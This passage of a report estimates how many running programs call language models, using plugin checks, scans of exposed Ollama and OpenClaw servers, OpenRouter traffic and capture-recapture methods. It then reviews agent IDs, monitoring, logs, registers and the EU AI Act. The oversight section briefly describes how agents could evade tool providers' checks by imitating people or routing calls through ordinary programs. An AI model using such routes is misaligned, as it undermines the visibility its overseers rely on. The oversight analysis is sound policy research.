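| Chatbot answers a question | 125 |

62.5% of the sites had a working chatbot, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Applying that share to the August 2024 list gives roughly 6,500 sites, give or take 700. Of the 37 chatbots that were visible but didn't answer, 30 used plugins that require the website owner to supply an API key. In 13 of those cases, the owner's OpenAI account had run out of quota, which no one could have learned from the website's code.

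Chatbots work more often on popular sites. An automated check of one widely used plugin found that it worked on 53% of all the sites that had it, but on 74% of those among the 100,000 most popular. A researcher who checked only well-known sites would therefore overestimate how often the plugin works, much as requiring a minimum number of stars distorts a survey of repositories.

There are also far fewer independent programs than sites. The most common plugin was on about 7,600 sites in April 2025, and its chatbots reach the model provider through the plugin maker's servers, so the provider could see them all as one customer.

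Kaya and colleagues excluded large customer-service products such as Zendesk and Intercom, as well as plugins with fewer than 50 installations. Their method also can't detect a model that leaves no marker on the website, such as one in the shop's email program or one that screens orders for fraud.

### Scanning the internet for model servers

Researchers can find some of the software that runs its own model by contacting internet addresses and checking which respond. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but if the owner changes this setting and no firewall blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can use the model.

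For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built HECATE, scanned all public IPv4 addresses (the older and more common type of internet address) almost every day for a year. On the last day, 13 February 2026, Ollama responded at 16,059 addresses. Over the whole year it responded at 152,137, or 9.5 times as many. About a quarter of these responded on only one day, and the median address responded on five. On an average day, around 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, so the total changed slowly despite the rapid turnover.

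The widely reported figure of 175,000 exposed Ollama servers is also a cumulative total. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and 13% produced nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS puts the persistent core at 23,000 hosts. The Hacker News (2026) described a layer of computing infrastructure that "spans 175,000 unique Ollama hosts", which readers could mistake for the number running at one time.

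Even a single day's scan counts addresses rather than servers. A rented cloud server may get a new address when it restarts, which would inflate a yearly total, and several machines can share one address. The scans also miss servers that are behind firewalls or password-protected gateways, have newer IPv6 addresses, or use a different port (the number that directs traffic to a particular program). Since Ollama is private by default, the servers a scan can't reach probably outnumber the ones it can.

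It is also unclear how many exposed servers do anything useful. Xu and colleagues requested only the version of Ollama and a list of installed models, and for ethical reasons sent no prompts. Their data contain some signs of neglect. For five security flaws, at most 2.9% of the addresses running a version of Ollama from before the fix had upgraded by the end of the study. Some of the servers may be forgotten experiments. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised support for tools, but a model can support tools without any program giving it any.

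Scans can also find agents such as OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Published counts of exposed copies differ by a factor of six. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives 21,639 on 31 January 2026, based on the title of the assistant's control page. The security company SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 in February, while Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March, according to longform.social. The dates and detection methods differ, so these figures don't show that the number rose and then fell.

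The total also depends on the unit counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* describes an earlier count in which SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses would have given a total 29% lower. Like Ollama, OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default. If an owner closes the port, the instance drops out of the count, although the agent may keep working as before.

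### What OpenRouter's traffic measures

Companies that handle model calls can tell that software is running because they receive its requests. One such company, OpenRouter, gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through one API. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 209 billion requests and 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 through November 2026, an average of about 15,000 tokens per request.

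OpenRouter estimates how much of this traffic comes from agents by giving each API key a score between 0 and 1. The score combines seven weighted signals, including how often the key's requests lead to tool calls, how many tools are available to the model in each request, and how much time passes between requests. OpenRouter labels a key agentic if it scores 0.5 or more, human if it scores below 0.25, and mixed otherwise. In October, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 6 turns and 1% for human keys. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human keys.

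In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending but only 21% of generations (individual replies from a model). Agents use so many tokens partly because they have to send their earlier work again with every request. Suppose each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the eightieth 80,000, so the whole task uses

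1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 80) = 3,240,000 tokens.

Eighty separate requests of 1,000 tokens each would use 80,000 tokens. The agent in this example also makes 80 calls but uses 40 times as many tokens. OpenRouter's averages for October show a similar gap, with 86,200 tokens per request for agentic keys and about 3,500 for human ones.

The choice of measure can therefore change which user looks largest. The table compares three imaginary customers on one day. The first and third send requests of the average size that OpenRouter reports for agentic and human keys, respectively. The second runs the shop's email program as an online service for 100 shops.

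| Customer | Keys | Requests | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a coding agent | 1 | 2,000 | 172 million |
| Seller of the email program | 1 | 102,000 | 51 million |
| Office where 50 people chat with a model | 50 | 2,500 | 9 million |

The developer uses the most tokens, the seller makes the most requests and the office has the most keys. None of these columns gives the number of programs. The office's 50 keys might all belong to copies of one chat application, while the seller's single key serves 100 businesses.

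One key can also serve several agents, and one agent can use several keys. If a key serves both an agent and a chat application, its score would combine the behaviour of the two. OpenRouter notes that its labels describe how a key behaves, and that a person could be closely supervising a key labelled agentic.

The "human" label may be more misleading for anyone counting software. The email program gives the model no tools and handles each email in short, separate requests, which could be minutes apart on a quiet day. The program could well score below 0.25 and count as human, although no person types its prompts. Many programs that use a model for one small task probably behave like this, so automated software may have produced many of the 79% of generations that came from keys without the agentic label.

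OpenRouter's total number of tokens was 25 times higher than in the previous twelve months, but the number of programs calling models didn't necessarily grow as much. OpenRouter attributes the growth to more requests and longer ones, and an existing customer who replaced a simple program with an agent would have contributed to both.

### Why one router's customers are not the market

OpenRouter says it "isn't the whole market", and its traffic can be roughly compared with OpenAI's for late 2025. In a16z's *The State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) report that OpenRouter was processing more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. OpenRouter's later report gives 5.4 trillion for the week of 1 December, or just under 0.8 trillion a day. On these figures, OpenAI's API carried roughly 8 to 11 times as much traffic as OpenRouter.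 OpenRouter had grown to about 36 trillion tokens a day by the last full week of November 2026, but that can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's figure from a year earlier.

OpenRouter's customers are also likely to be unusual. Developers have most reason to use a router if they want to compare models or switch between them, and a large company with a contract for one provider's models may not need one. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Customers who look for the cheapest suitable model would probably make this shift sooner than others. Even on OpenRouter, models without public weights received nearly three-quarters of the spending.

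A survey of businesses found a different split. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic held about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google's Gemini about 20%, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and its figures predate most of the open-weight growth on OpenRouter, so the two sources don't directly contradict each other. Fortune also notes that the usual data on app and website traffic omit API use, which companies prefer for building AI into their own systems.

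Counting accounts has a similar limitation. Aubakirova and Midha put the number of developers using OpenRouter at over 5 million, but one developer may have tried a model for an afternoon while another may maintain 20 programs that use the service every day. Surveys that ask whether a business uses AI count businesses rather than programs. The shop with its one email program and a bank with 400 programs that call a model would each add one to the total, if the person answering the survey knew about the programs.

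## Turning partial counts into an estimate

No published study has counted running model-calling components directly, so an estimate has to combine counts from earlier links in the chain. Starting from public repositories with an SDK, it looks like this:

*N* = (*R* × *c* × *d* × *k* × *i*) + *P* + *U*

The result, *N*, is the number of call sites in all running copies of software. Leaving out *k* gives the number of running programs.

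| Symbol | Factor | Nearest evidence | Measured for the right population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | Public repositories with an LLM SDK | 1.13 million in August 2025 | Yes, but out of date |
| *c* | Share of them that call a model | 52% of keyword search results used a model library | No |
| *d* | Share of those that somebody has deployed | 62.5% of websites with a chatbot plugin had a working chatbot | No |
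| *k* | Call sites per repository | About 8 chat calls in popular Python projects, 12 call sites in popular agents | Only for popular projects |
| *i* | Running instances per deployed repository, across everyone who runs it | 10 million accounts for one product | No |
| *P* | Running call sites in private code | 81.5% of GitHub contributions go to private repositories | No |
| *U* | Running call sites in public code without an SDK | 84% of open-source Android apps that use a provider's API do so without the provider's SDK | No |

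*R* is the only figure that counts what the formula needs. The 52% comes from the candidates Zine and colleagues checked. Many of those only matched a loose search term, so *c* is probably higher than 52%.

The total depends on how much private code calls a model. The Linux news site It's FOSS reports that 63% of GitHub's repositories are public, although most contributions go to private ones. If private and public repositories are equally likely to call a model, including the private ones multiplies the total by 1.6. If the number of model calls is proportional to the number of contributions, the multiplier is 5.4. There is little evidence for either assumption, and both estimates leave out code that companies keep outside GitHub.

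Multiplying averages also assumes that the number of call sites in a project is unrelated to the number of running instances. Suppose one project has a single call site and 1,000 instances, and another has 57 call sites and one instance. Together they have 1,057 running call sites. The averages are 29 call sites and 500.5 instances, so the formula gives 2 × 29 × 500.5, or about 29,000.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

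A detector's count includes some false detections and omits the cases it missed. Multiplying the count by the precision leaves the correct detections. These make up a share of all true cases equal to the recall, so dividing by the recall gives the total:

true count = detections × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a scanner reports 1,000 programs, 90% of its reports are correct, and it finds 75% of the programs that call a model. The true count is then 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1,200. If the share it finds could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the true count could be between 1,000 and 1,500.

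Zine and colleagues confirmed 5,398 repositories. Correcting for a precision of 96.7% would reduce that count to about 5,220, which is probably too low because the precision figure applies to single detections rather than repositories. A check of 90 rejected candidates found no misses, which suggests that recall among the candidates is at least about 97%, so the correction for misses among them is also small. But the formula requires recall among all comparable projects, including those the search never returned. If the search returned only half of them, the corrected count would be about 10,400.

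Precision also changes with the population. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the repositories that call a model and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 repositories of which half call a model, it makes 4,500 correct detections and 50 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Among 10,000 of which only 100 call a model, it makes 90 correct detections and 99 false ones, for a precision of 48%. A researcher who applied the first precision to the second group, and corrected for the 10% of calling repositories the detector misses, would estimate 208 repositories instead of 100. Precision measured on popular AI projects is therefore a poor guide to precision on public repositories in general, where about 0.3% have an SDK, according to GitHub's figures.

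### Estimating from the overlap between two lists

Recall is hard to measure when nobody knows how many true cases exist. Capture-recapture estimates that number by comparing two incomplete lists. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) traces the method to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930, who used it to estimate wildlife populations.

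Here is an invented example. One scanner lists 400 repositories that call a model, another lists 300, and 150 are on both lists. The second scanner has found 150 of the first scanner's 400, or 37.5%. If it finds the same share of all such repositories, its 300 must be 37.5% of the total:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800

Together the two lists contain 550 different repositories, so the estimate implies that 250 are on neither. In 1951 Chapman published a version that corrects a bias in small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 798 here. The 95% range is roughly 730 to 870 if sampling error is the only source of error.

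That range is valid only if the scanners miss repositories independently, every repository is equally easy to find, and the researcher matches the lists correctly. If 30 of the shared repositories appeared under different names on the two lists, the overlap would fall to 120 and the estimate would rise to 1,000.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Eick and colleagues treated the defects each reviewer found in a design as a separate list. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), nobody knew the true number of defects in those reviews. Briand and colleagues later tested the method on four documents, after putting 15 to 29 known defects in each. An experiment closer to comparing code scanners extracted the links in one citation network in two mechanical ways and used the results as the two lists. It had no true count to compare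 with the estimate.

### Why scanners that look for the same SDKs give too low a figure

Two scanners tend to find the same easy cases. Suppose 1,000 programs call a model, half through a well-known SDK and half with hand-coded requests. Each scanner finds 80% of the first half and 10% of the second, and within each half they miss programs independently.

| How the program calls a model | Programs | Found by scanner A | Found by scanner B | Found by both |
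|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through an SDK | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Handwritten request | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 325 |

The estimate is 450 × 450 ÷ 325, or about 623. This is more than a third too low, even though neither scanner influences the other, because a program on one list is more likely than average to be on the other. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same effect in lists of people. Lists can also depend on each other directly. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that when the police in Norway know about a work-related death, the doctor who writes the death certificate probably does too. Two scanners would be linked in a similar way if one copied its list of known SDKs from the other.

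Now suppose neither scanner can detect handwritten requests. The lists would have 400 programs each and share 320, which gives an estimate of 500. This is the right number of programs with an SDK, but the estimate would be the same however many others used handwritten requests. Code that neither scanner can detect doesn't affect any of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate can't include it.

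Early attempts to measure the web had both problems. Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between search engines to estimate that the web had 320 million pages, and regarded this as a lower bound because the engines tended to index the same pages. A textbook from the Stanford NLP Group calls the assumption that engines choose pages independently "far from true". Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data in 2004, allowing for some pages being easier to find than others. Their estimate was about 2.5 times as high, according to Paris and colleagues.

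Scanning repeatedly with one tool doesn't avoid the problem. Paris and colleagues used 15 crawls of German university websites that one program made over eight years. They modelled the share of a crawl's addresses that reappear *t* years later as *c* × *α*^*t*, where *c* is the share of reachable pages that each crawl captures and *α* is the share of pages that survive a year. They estimated *c* at 46% and *α* at 73%. The 46% is a share of only the pages that this crawler could reach with its settings. The model also assumes that each crawl is roughly a random sample. A code scanner run twice on the same repositories would find the same SDKs both times and appear to have missed nothing.

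*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that researchers with only two lists cannot test whether the lists are independent. A third list lets them check each pair, but they must still make an assumption about how all three interact. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that this assumption places no restriction on the observed data. Two researchers using different assumptions could therefore fit the same lists equally well and reach different totals.

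A second list works better if it misses things for a different reason than the first. Theodoro (2026) tested this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, counting AI agents' actions rather than programs. Each run replayed 24 recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in total, while two telemetry logs (automatic records of what the software does) lost data in the same outage. A separate ledger kept the true count. With only the two telemetry logs, the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, and its 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then merged the logs into one list and compared it with the state of the system at the end of the run, which lacks any change that a later action had undone. The interval now contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs (97%), or 90% of runs if another 23 excluded for technical faults are counted as failures.

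The comparison worked because an outage and a later change are mostly unrelated. On average, the end state showed 60% of the actions, whether or not both telemetry logs had lost them. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end state couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before, so an analyst would have seen no sign of the problem in the results.

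### Which unknown matters most

Giving each factor a low and a high value shows how uncertainty builds up when the factors are multiplied. The ranges below are illustrative, and those for *d* and *i* are little more than guesses. *R* stays at 1.13 million, and the calculation leaves out private and undeclared code.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, share that call a model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
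| *d*, share deployed | 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 |
| *k*, call sites per repository | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| *i*, running instances per deployed repository | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Multiplying all the low values gives 34,000 running call sites, and multiplying all the high values gives 6.1 billion. It is unlikely that every factor is at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, the widths combine on a logarithmic scale in the same way as ordinary independent errors:

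log *W* = √[(log 1.8)² + (log 25)² + (log 4)² + (log 1,000)²]

Here *W* is the high end of the combined range divided by the low end. It comes to about 2,400, with a range of roughly 300,000 to 700 million. This is far too wide to use as an estimate, but it does indicate which measurements would help:

| Factor known exactly | Combined high ÷ low |
|---|---|
| None | 2,400 |
| *c* | 2,300 |
| *k* | 2,100 |
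| *d* | 1,200 |
| *i* | 35 |

Better parsers would therefore hardly narrow the range of the total estimate, although most published measurements concern what parsers can find. The number of running instances would remain the largest source of uncertainty as long as its guessed range was wider than 25-fold.

### When one product has most of the instances

The average number of instances per program is difficult to measure because a few programs may have nearly all of them. If 9,999 of 10,000 deployed programs have two running instances each and the other has 10 million, the average is about 1,000. A random sample of 100 programs has a 99% chance of missing the large one, in which case the estimated total would be 20,000 instances, about 500 times too low. If the sample included the large program, the estimate would be a billion, about 100 times too high.

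*Evolutionary Dynamics of the World Wide Web* reports that the number of pages per website follows a similarly uneven distribution, a power law in which small sites are very common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. If the share of programs with more than *x* instances is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), the average is finite only if *a* is greater than 1. When *a* is only slightly above 1, even large samples can give very different averages. There seems to be no published measurement of *a* for model-calling software.

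Popular repositories are an especially risky sample for estimating instances. They probably have more users than most projects, so their average number of instances would be too high for the typical repository. But the largest products may have no public repository, so the same average could be far too low for software as a whole. It would be safer to count the instances of the largest products individually and sample only the rest. The number of call sites varies less, but the average of 12 in the agents that Weng and colleagues studied is still a poor guide to other projects.

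### Studies that could measure the missing factors

| Design | What it could identify | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of public repositories | *c*, *k* and the number of public projects that call a model without an SDK | Deployment, instances, private code |
| Audits inside consenting organisations | All the factors, including private code, for those organisations | Organisations that refuse |
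| Counts by model providers | Requests, active keys and customers | Number of programs, local models |

Lawrence and Giles moved from overlap to random sampling for their second measurement of the web, in 1999. As Chalmers reported, they tested random internet addresses for web servers and estimated that 2.8 million servers were open to the public. They took 2,500 servers at random, found an average of 289 pages on each, and multiplied that average by 2.8 million to get about 800 million pages. This was 2.5 times their earlier figure, though the web had grown in between. Random sampling doesn't depend on how search engines overlap, but a few more very large sites in the sample could have changed the average a good deal.

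A simple random sample of 10,000 public repositories would include only about 29 with an SDK. Researchers could instead draw 1,000 from GitHub's 1.13 million repositories with an SDK, which would measure *c* to within about three percentage points, and take a separate sample from the other 394 million. Even if they found no model calls in 10,000 of those, up to 0.03%, or about 118,000 repositories, could still contain one.

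Audits could provide the two different kinds of list that capture-recapture needs. An auditor would scan all of an organisation's code for programs that call a model, record for a month which programs contact one over the network, and match the results. Suppose the scan finds 80 programs, the network logs show 60, and 48 are in both. The formula gives 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100. But if 20 of the 80 never ran that month, they don't belong in a count of running programs, and the estimate falls to 60 × 60 ÷ 48 = 75. The auditor would therefore also need deployment records.

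Matching would be the hardest part. In Theodoro's simulations of agents that manage computer infrastructure, the interval contained the true count 95% of the time when the logs shared exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when the analysis matched actions by their effects. That rate also fell to 76% when agents ran many actions through a script that the logs recorded as one entry. A company that sends every model call through one gateway with one key could have the same problem, because its network logs might show one program instead of 50. Giving each program its own credential would help. Local models would still be missing from the network logs, and a local workflow with no source code to scan could be missing from both lists.

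Providers already have records of far more calls than any audit could collect, but to estimate the number of instances, they would need to know how many requests a typical instance makes. OpenRouter's 209 billion requests in a year would correspond to about 1.1 million instances if each made 500 requests a day, or 115 million if each made five. Providers could make a direct count by asking customers to attach a program identifier to each request, if customers used the identifiers consistently. They would also have to compare their records, because a program that uses three providers would otherwise be counted three times.

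## Oversight schemes that rely on a list of agents

Identifiers could help with overseeing agents as well as counting programs, because a company or government could use them to find out whose agent did something and stop that agent. Other schemes rely on registers, inventories or public notices. These differ in what one entry represents and in the harm a missing entry causes.

A payment service that checks the identifier of each agent contacting it needs accurate records only for those agents. A regulator that wants every copy of a faulty agent switched off needs to know about all of them. Anyone who wants to know how many agents are used in hospitals needs either a complete list or a good estimate of how many the list omits.

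| Scheme | What one entry stands for | Who makes it | Trigger | How complete it has to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Usually one running instance | Whoever operates the agent | A significant action, such as a payment | Complete among agents that use a given service |
| Monitoring and activity logs | An action or exchange | The company that serves the agent, model or tool | Use of the service | Complete for what that company handles |
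| Public technical registers | A published agent or tool | Its publisher | Publication, by choice | Good enough for finding agents |
| Company directories | An agent's identity | The company | Creation of the agent | Complete, if the company uses it to control access |
| Curated indexes | A product | Researchers | The researchers' selection rules | A good sample |
| EU database | An AI system, or a public body's use of one | The system's provider, and public bodies that use it | Sale or first use in a listed high-risk area | Complete within the legal duty |
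| US federal inventories | A use case | Each agency | Annual reporting | Complete within the legal duty |
| UK transparency records | An algorithmic tool | The public body | Influence on decisions that affect the public, or direct contact with the public | Complete within the official requirement |
| New York City hiring audits | An audit of a hiring tool | The employer | Use of a tool that weighs heavily in hiring | Complete within the legal duty |

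### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assess three ways for outsiders to learn who uses agents, where, why and how. They do not call for immediate adoption, because the measures could also expose a lot about users.

The first measure is an agent identifier, a mark on some of an agent's outputs that shows the recipient an agent is involved. It could be a watermark on a picture or an extra header on a request to another program. If the shop lets its email program issue refunds through a payment company, each refund request could carry an identifier, and the payment company could refuse any agent's request that lacks one.

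Someone has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. Showing that an agent is involved would be enough to measure agent traffic but not to count agents. An identifier for a particular agent can link to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, a record that might include safety test results for the underlying system, the tools this copy can use, and the names of its user and developer. If the refunds turned out to be fraudulent, a regulator could use the identifier to find the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate the agent or shut it down.

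The second measure is real-time monitoring, in which a company checks an agent's activity as it happens and can block it. Monitoring doesn't require an advance list of agents or stored records. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because software has to decide immediately. Some problems, such as price collusion, are visible only across several agents, and to detect them the monitor needs identifiers that show which agents dealt with each other.

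Activity logs, the third measure, keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The company serving the agent can log everything it does, but a tool provider can log only the requests that reach the tool. Logs can also be deleted before harm appears. Some business customers have agreements under which the model provider keeps no logs, though Google's version still kept them for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote.

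All three measures depend mainly on the deployer, which in this paper means the organisation that runs an agent, or its underlying model, and serves it to users. Chan and colleagues thought deployers probably handled a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. Open-weight models have since come to account for most of OpenRouter's traffic. The companies that host these models are also deployers, but an overseer would have to deal with many more deployers as a result.

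Users who run a downloaded model themselves bypass deployers. Chan and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. Companies that rent out computing power could look for very large deployments and ask for proof that the user has adopted the visibility measures, and tool providers could refuse agents without identifiers. Neither measure would detect the email program if it ran on the shop's own computer with a local model and only wrote summaries, because it would use little computing power and no outside tool. Agents can also avoid a tool provider's checks by using its website as a person would.

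### Why an identifier for all software could be infeasible

A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is more precise about what an identifier attaches to. It defines an agent instance as a model together with its tools, memory and history of interactions for a particular user, and compares the instance's ID to the number an operating system gives each running program. If the email program counts as an agent, a thousand shops running it would need a thousand IDs. Sub-agents could have their own IDs, linked to the agent that started them.

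Existing identifiers can't reliably track an agent across services. A login token works for only one service, so it can't connect an agent's activity on a travel site with its activity at a bank. An IP address may change, and several users may share it. An agent ID could also hold certificates, such as a statement of which tools the agent can access, and a link to the person or company responsible for the agent. That link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could keep the name and reveal it only when someone has a legal claim.

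IDs don't automatically produce a list of agents. The paper leaves open whether there should be a registry of certain IDs. Without one, only the services that had seen an ID would know about it.

A service that deals only with agents could require an ID from all of them. If it also receives requests from ordinary software, a request without an ID might come from an agent or from a conventional program that never had one. Requiring IDs from all software would remove the ambiguity, but Chan and colleagues write that this "could be infeasible, since traditional software programs do not have IDs". As a stopgap, they suggest tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. These would work only if agents behave differently enough from people and from other programs.

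The behaviour of a program like the shop's may not show whether it calls a language model. A refund request sent by a fixed rule ("refund any order more than ten days late") can be identical, character for character, to one sent because a model read the customer's complaint. The payment company would have to rely on the shop to say which it was.

A service could instead offer agents a separate channel and attract them to it with a simpler interface or higher request limits. If a malicious prompt began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close that channel and leave the one for people open. Chan and colleagues worry that too few agents might use the channel, in which case closing it would miss much of their activity. They are less concerned that other software might use it, because the channel's rules would apply to that software too. An agent could also write an ordinary program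 that contacts the service on its behalf, which makes agents' traffic hard to separate from other software's even in principle.

Some parts of this infrastructure are useful without wide adoption. An oversight layer, which lets a person or a trusted system review an agent's actions and reject some of them, is useful even to the first company that installs one, whereas an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it.

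Being listed doesn't make an agent trustworthy. Chan and colleagues illustrate the risk of relying on certificates with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A voluntary list of safe agents could similarly attract the operators with the most to gain from looking safe.

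### Registers for finding agents

Most of the agent registers that engineers are building are meant to help people and programs find agents and tools they can use, rather than to support oversight. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five of these registers, which differ even in what each entry represents.

The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. A publisher logs in with a GitHub account and uploads a description. Counting the registry's entries would give a number of tool servers, not of the agents that use them. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, has no central list. An agent's operator instead puts a file describing the agent, called an agent card, at a standard address on the operator's own website. Anyone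 counting these cards would have to know which websites to check.

The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service stores its records across many computers and identifies each record by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. An edited record gets a new fingerprint, so counting fingerprints would count some agents more than once, just as counting versions overstates the number of packages.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID comes closest to a tool for oversight. It is a directory in which a company gives its agents identities, manages them from creation to retirement, and sets conditions for what they may access. If the company's systems refuse any agent without an identity, developers have a strong reason to register theirs. But this works only for systems that check. The email program might never need an identity of its own if it reads a shared mailbox with an employee's password and calls a model with a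 key from the machine's settings.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal, with a working prototype, for a register of agents that resembles PyPI or npm but contains more information. A publisher would submit a manifest that declares what the agent can do, which permissions it needs and what it depends on. The register checks the manifest, links it to evidence such as test results for that exact version, and keeps a permanent log of whether the agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked. Searches take this status into account by default.

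Revoking a dangerous agent's entry in AgentHub could make the agent harder to find, but would not by itself stop copies that people have already installed. Pautsch and colleagues expect running agents to need separate directory services. A company that built the email program for itself would have no reason to publish it on AgentHub. An incomplete list is a modest problem for AgentHub's own purpose, because people looking for an agent just have fewer to choose from.

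### Indexes of well-known products

Researchers also compile lists by hand. The AI Agent Index, an academic list of agents' technical and safety features, covered 67 systems in its first edition and 30 in its second. The second edition is shorter because its selection criteria were narrower, even though the number of agents in use was growing quickly.

*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tracks 50 agents and scores them partly on signs of adoption, such as GitHub stars, downloads and installations. Each entry is a product, however many people use it, so Cline, a coding agent with 3.7 million installations in Microsoft's marketplace for code-editor extensions, counts as one entry.

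The researchers could observe a public GitHub repository for only 35 of the 50 agents. Agents with no public repository or marketplace listing score zero on those signs of adoption, which Gao and colleagues call a "measurement boundary" rather than a judgement of quality. OpenAI's Codex scores zero for this reason, yet it is among the 40 open-source agents whose code Weng and colleagues read. OpenAI uses the name for several products, some of which run on its own servers, so the two studies may have looked at different ones. Even a careful list of 50 well-known agents can therefore be unclear about what an entry covers.

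These indexes can be used to compare well-known products. They were never meant to be complete, and an agent's absence from one is not evidence of whether it exists or is safe.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to register high-risk AI systems rather than agents. Annex III lists the high-risk areas, which include schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. A system's provider, usually the company that developed it, has to register it before selling it or putting it into use. According to a recital to the Act (reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya), public authorities should also register their use of such a system, while other users may do so voluntarily. Most of the information will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control will go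 into a section that only the authorities can read.

The email program would not appear in the database, because summarising customers' emails is not listed in Annex III. A version that ranks job applicants would appear, because that is a high-risk use. It would have one entry if a thousand private companies bought it, plus up to a thousand registrations of use if the buyers were town councils instead.

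A provider can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it is in a listed area, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system and document its reasoning, which national authorities can demand to see. Earlier drafts of this year's amendments would have dropped the registration requirement, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps it but requires less information.

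Keeping these entries in the database should help authorities check doubtful cases, because they can look up the systems whose providers exempted themselves. But it won't reveal systems whose providers wrongly assumed that Annex III didn't apply, or had never heard of it.

The duty to register now formally applies before the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated this October, gives the same dates. But the regulation did not postpone the separate article that contains the duty to register. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk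 AI systems*, that duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026.

Henning (2026) reports in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission has also delayed the database itself and now plans to set it up in the second half of 2027. On a literal reading, companies already have to register high-risk systems, even though the database doesn't exist and the high-risk classification doesn't yet apply. For now, the database provides no evidence of how many such systems there are or how many providers would comply.

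Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers of software products to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies. Like a manifest, such a list could omit model calls that use a handwritten request or go through another library.

### Government inventories and New York's hiring law

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI use cases every year. A use case is a purpose for which an agency uses AI, so an agency with ten programs that summarise letters might report one use case or ten. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses.

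The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. A model that summarises internal documents would often fall outside its scope.

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions, or to assist substantially with them, must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. There is no central register, so anyone who wants a list has to visit employers' websites one by one, as researchers did when they tested the law.

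### How complete the official lists are

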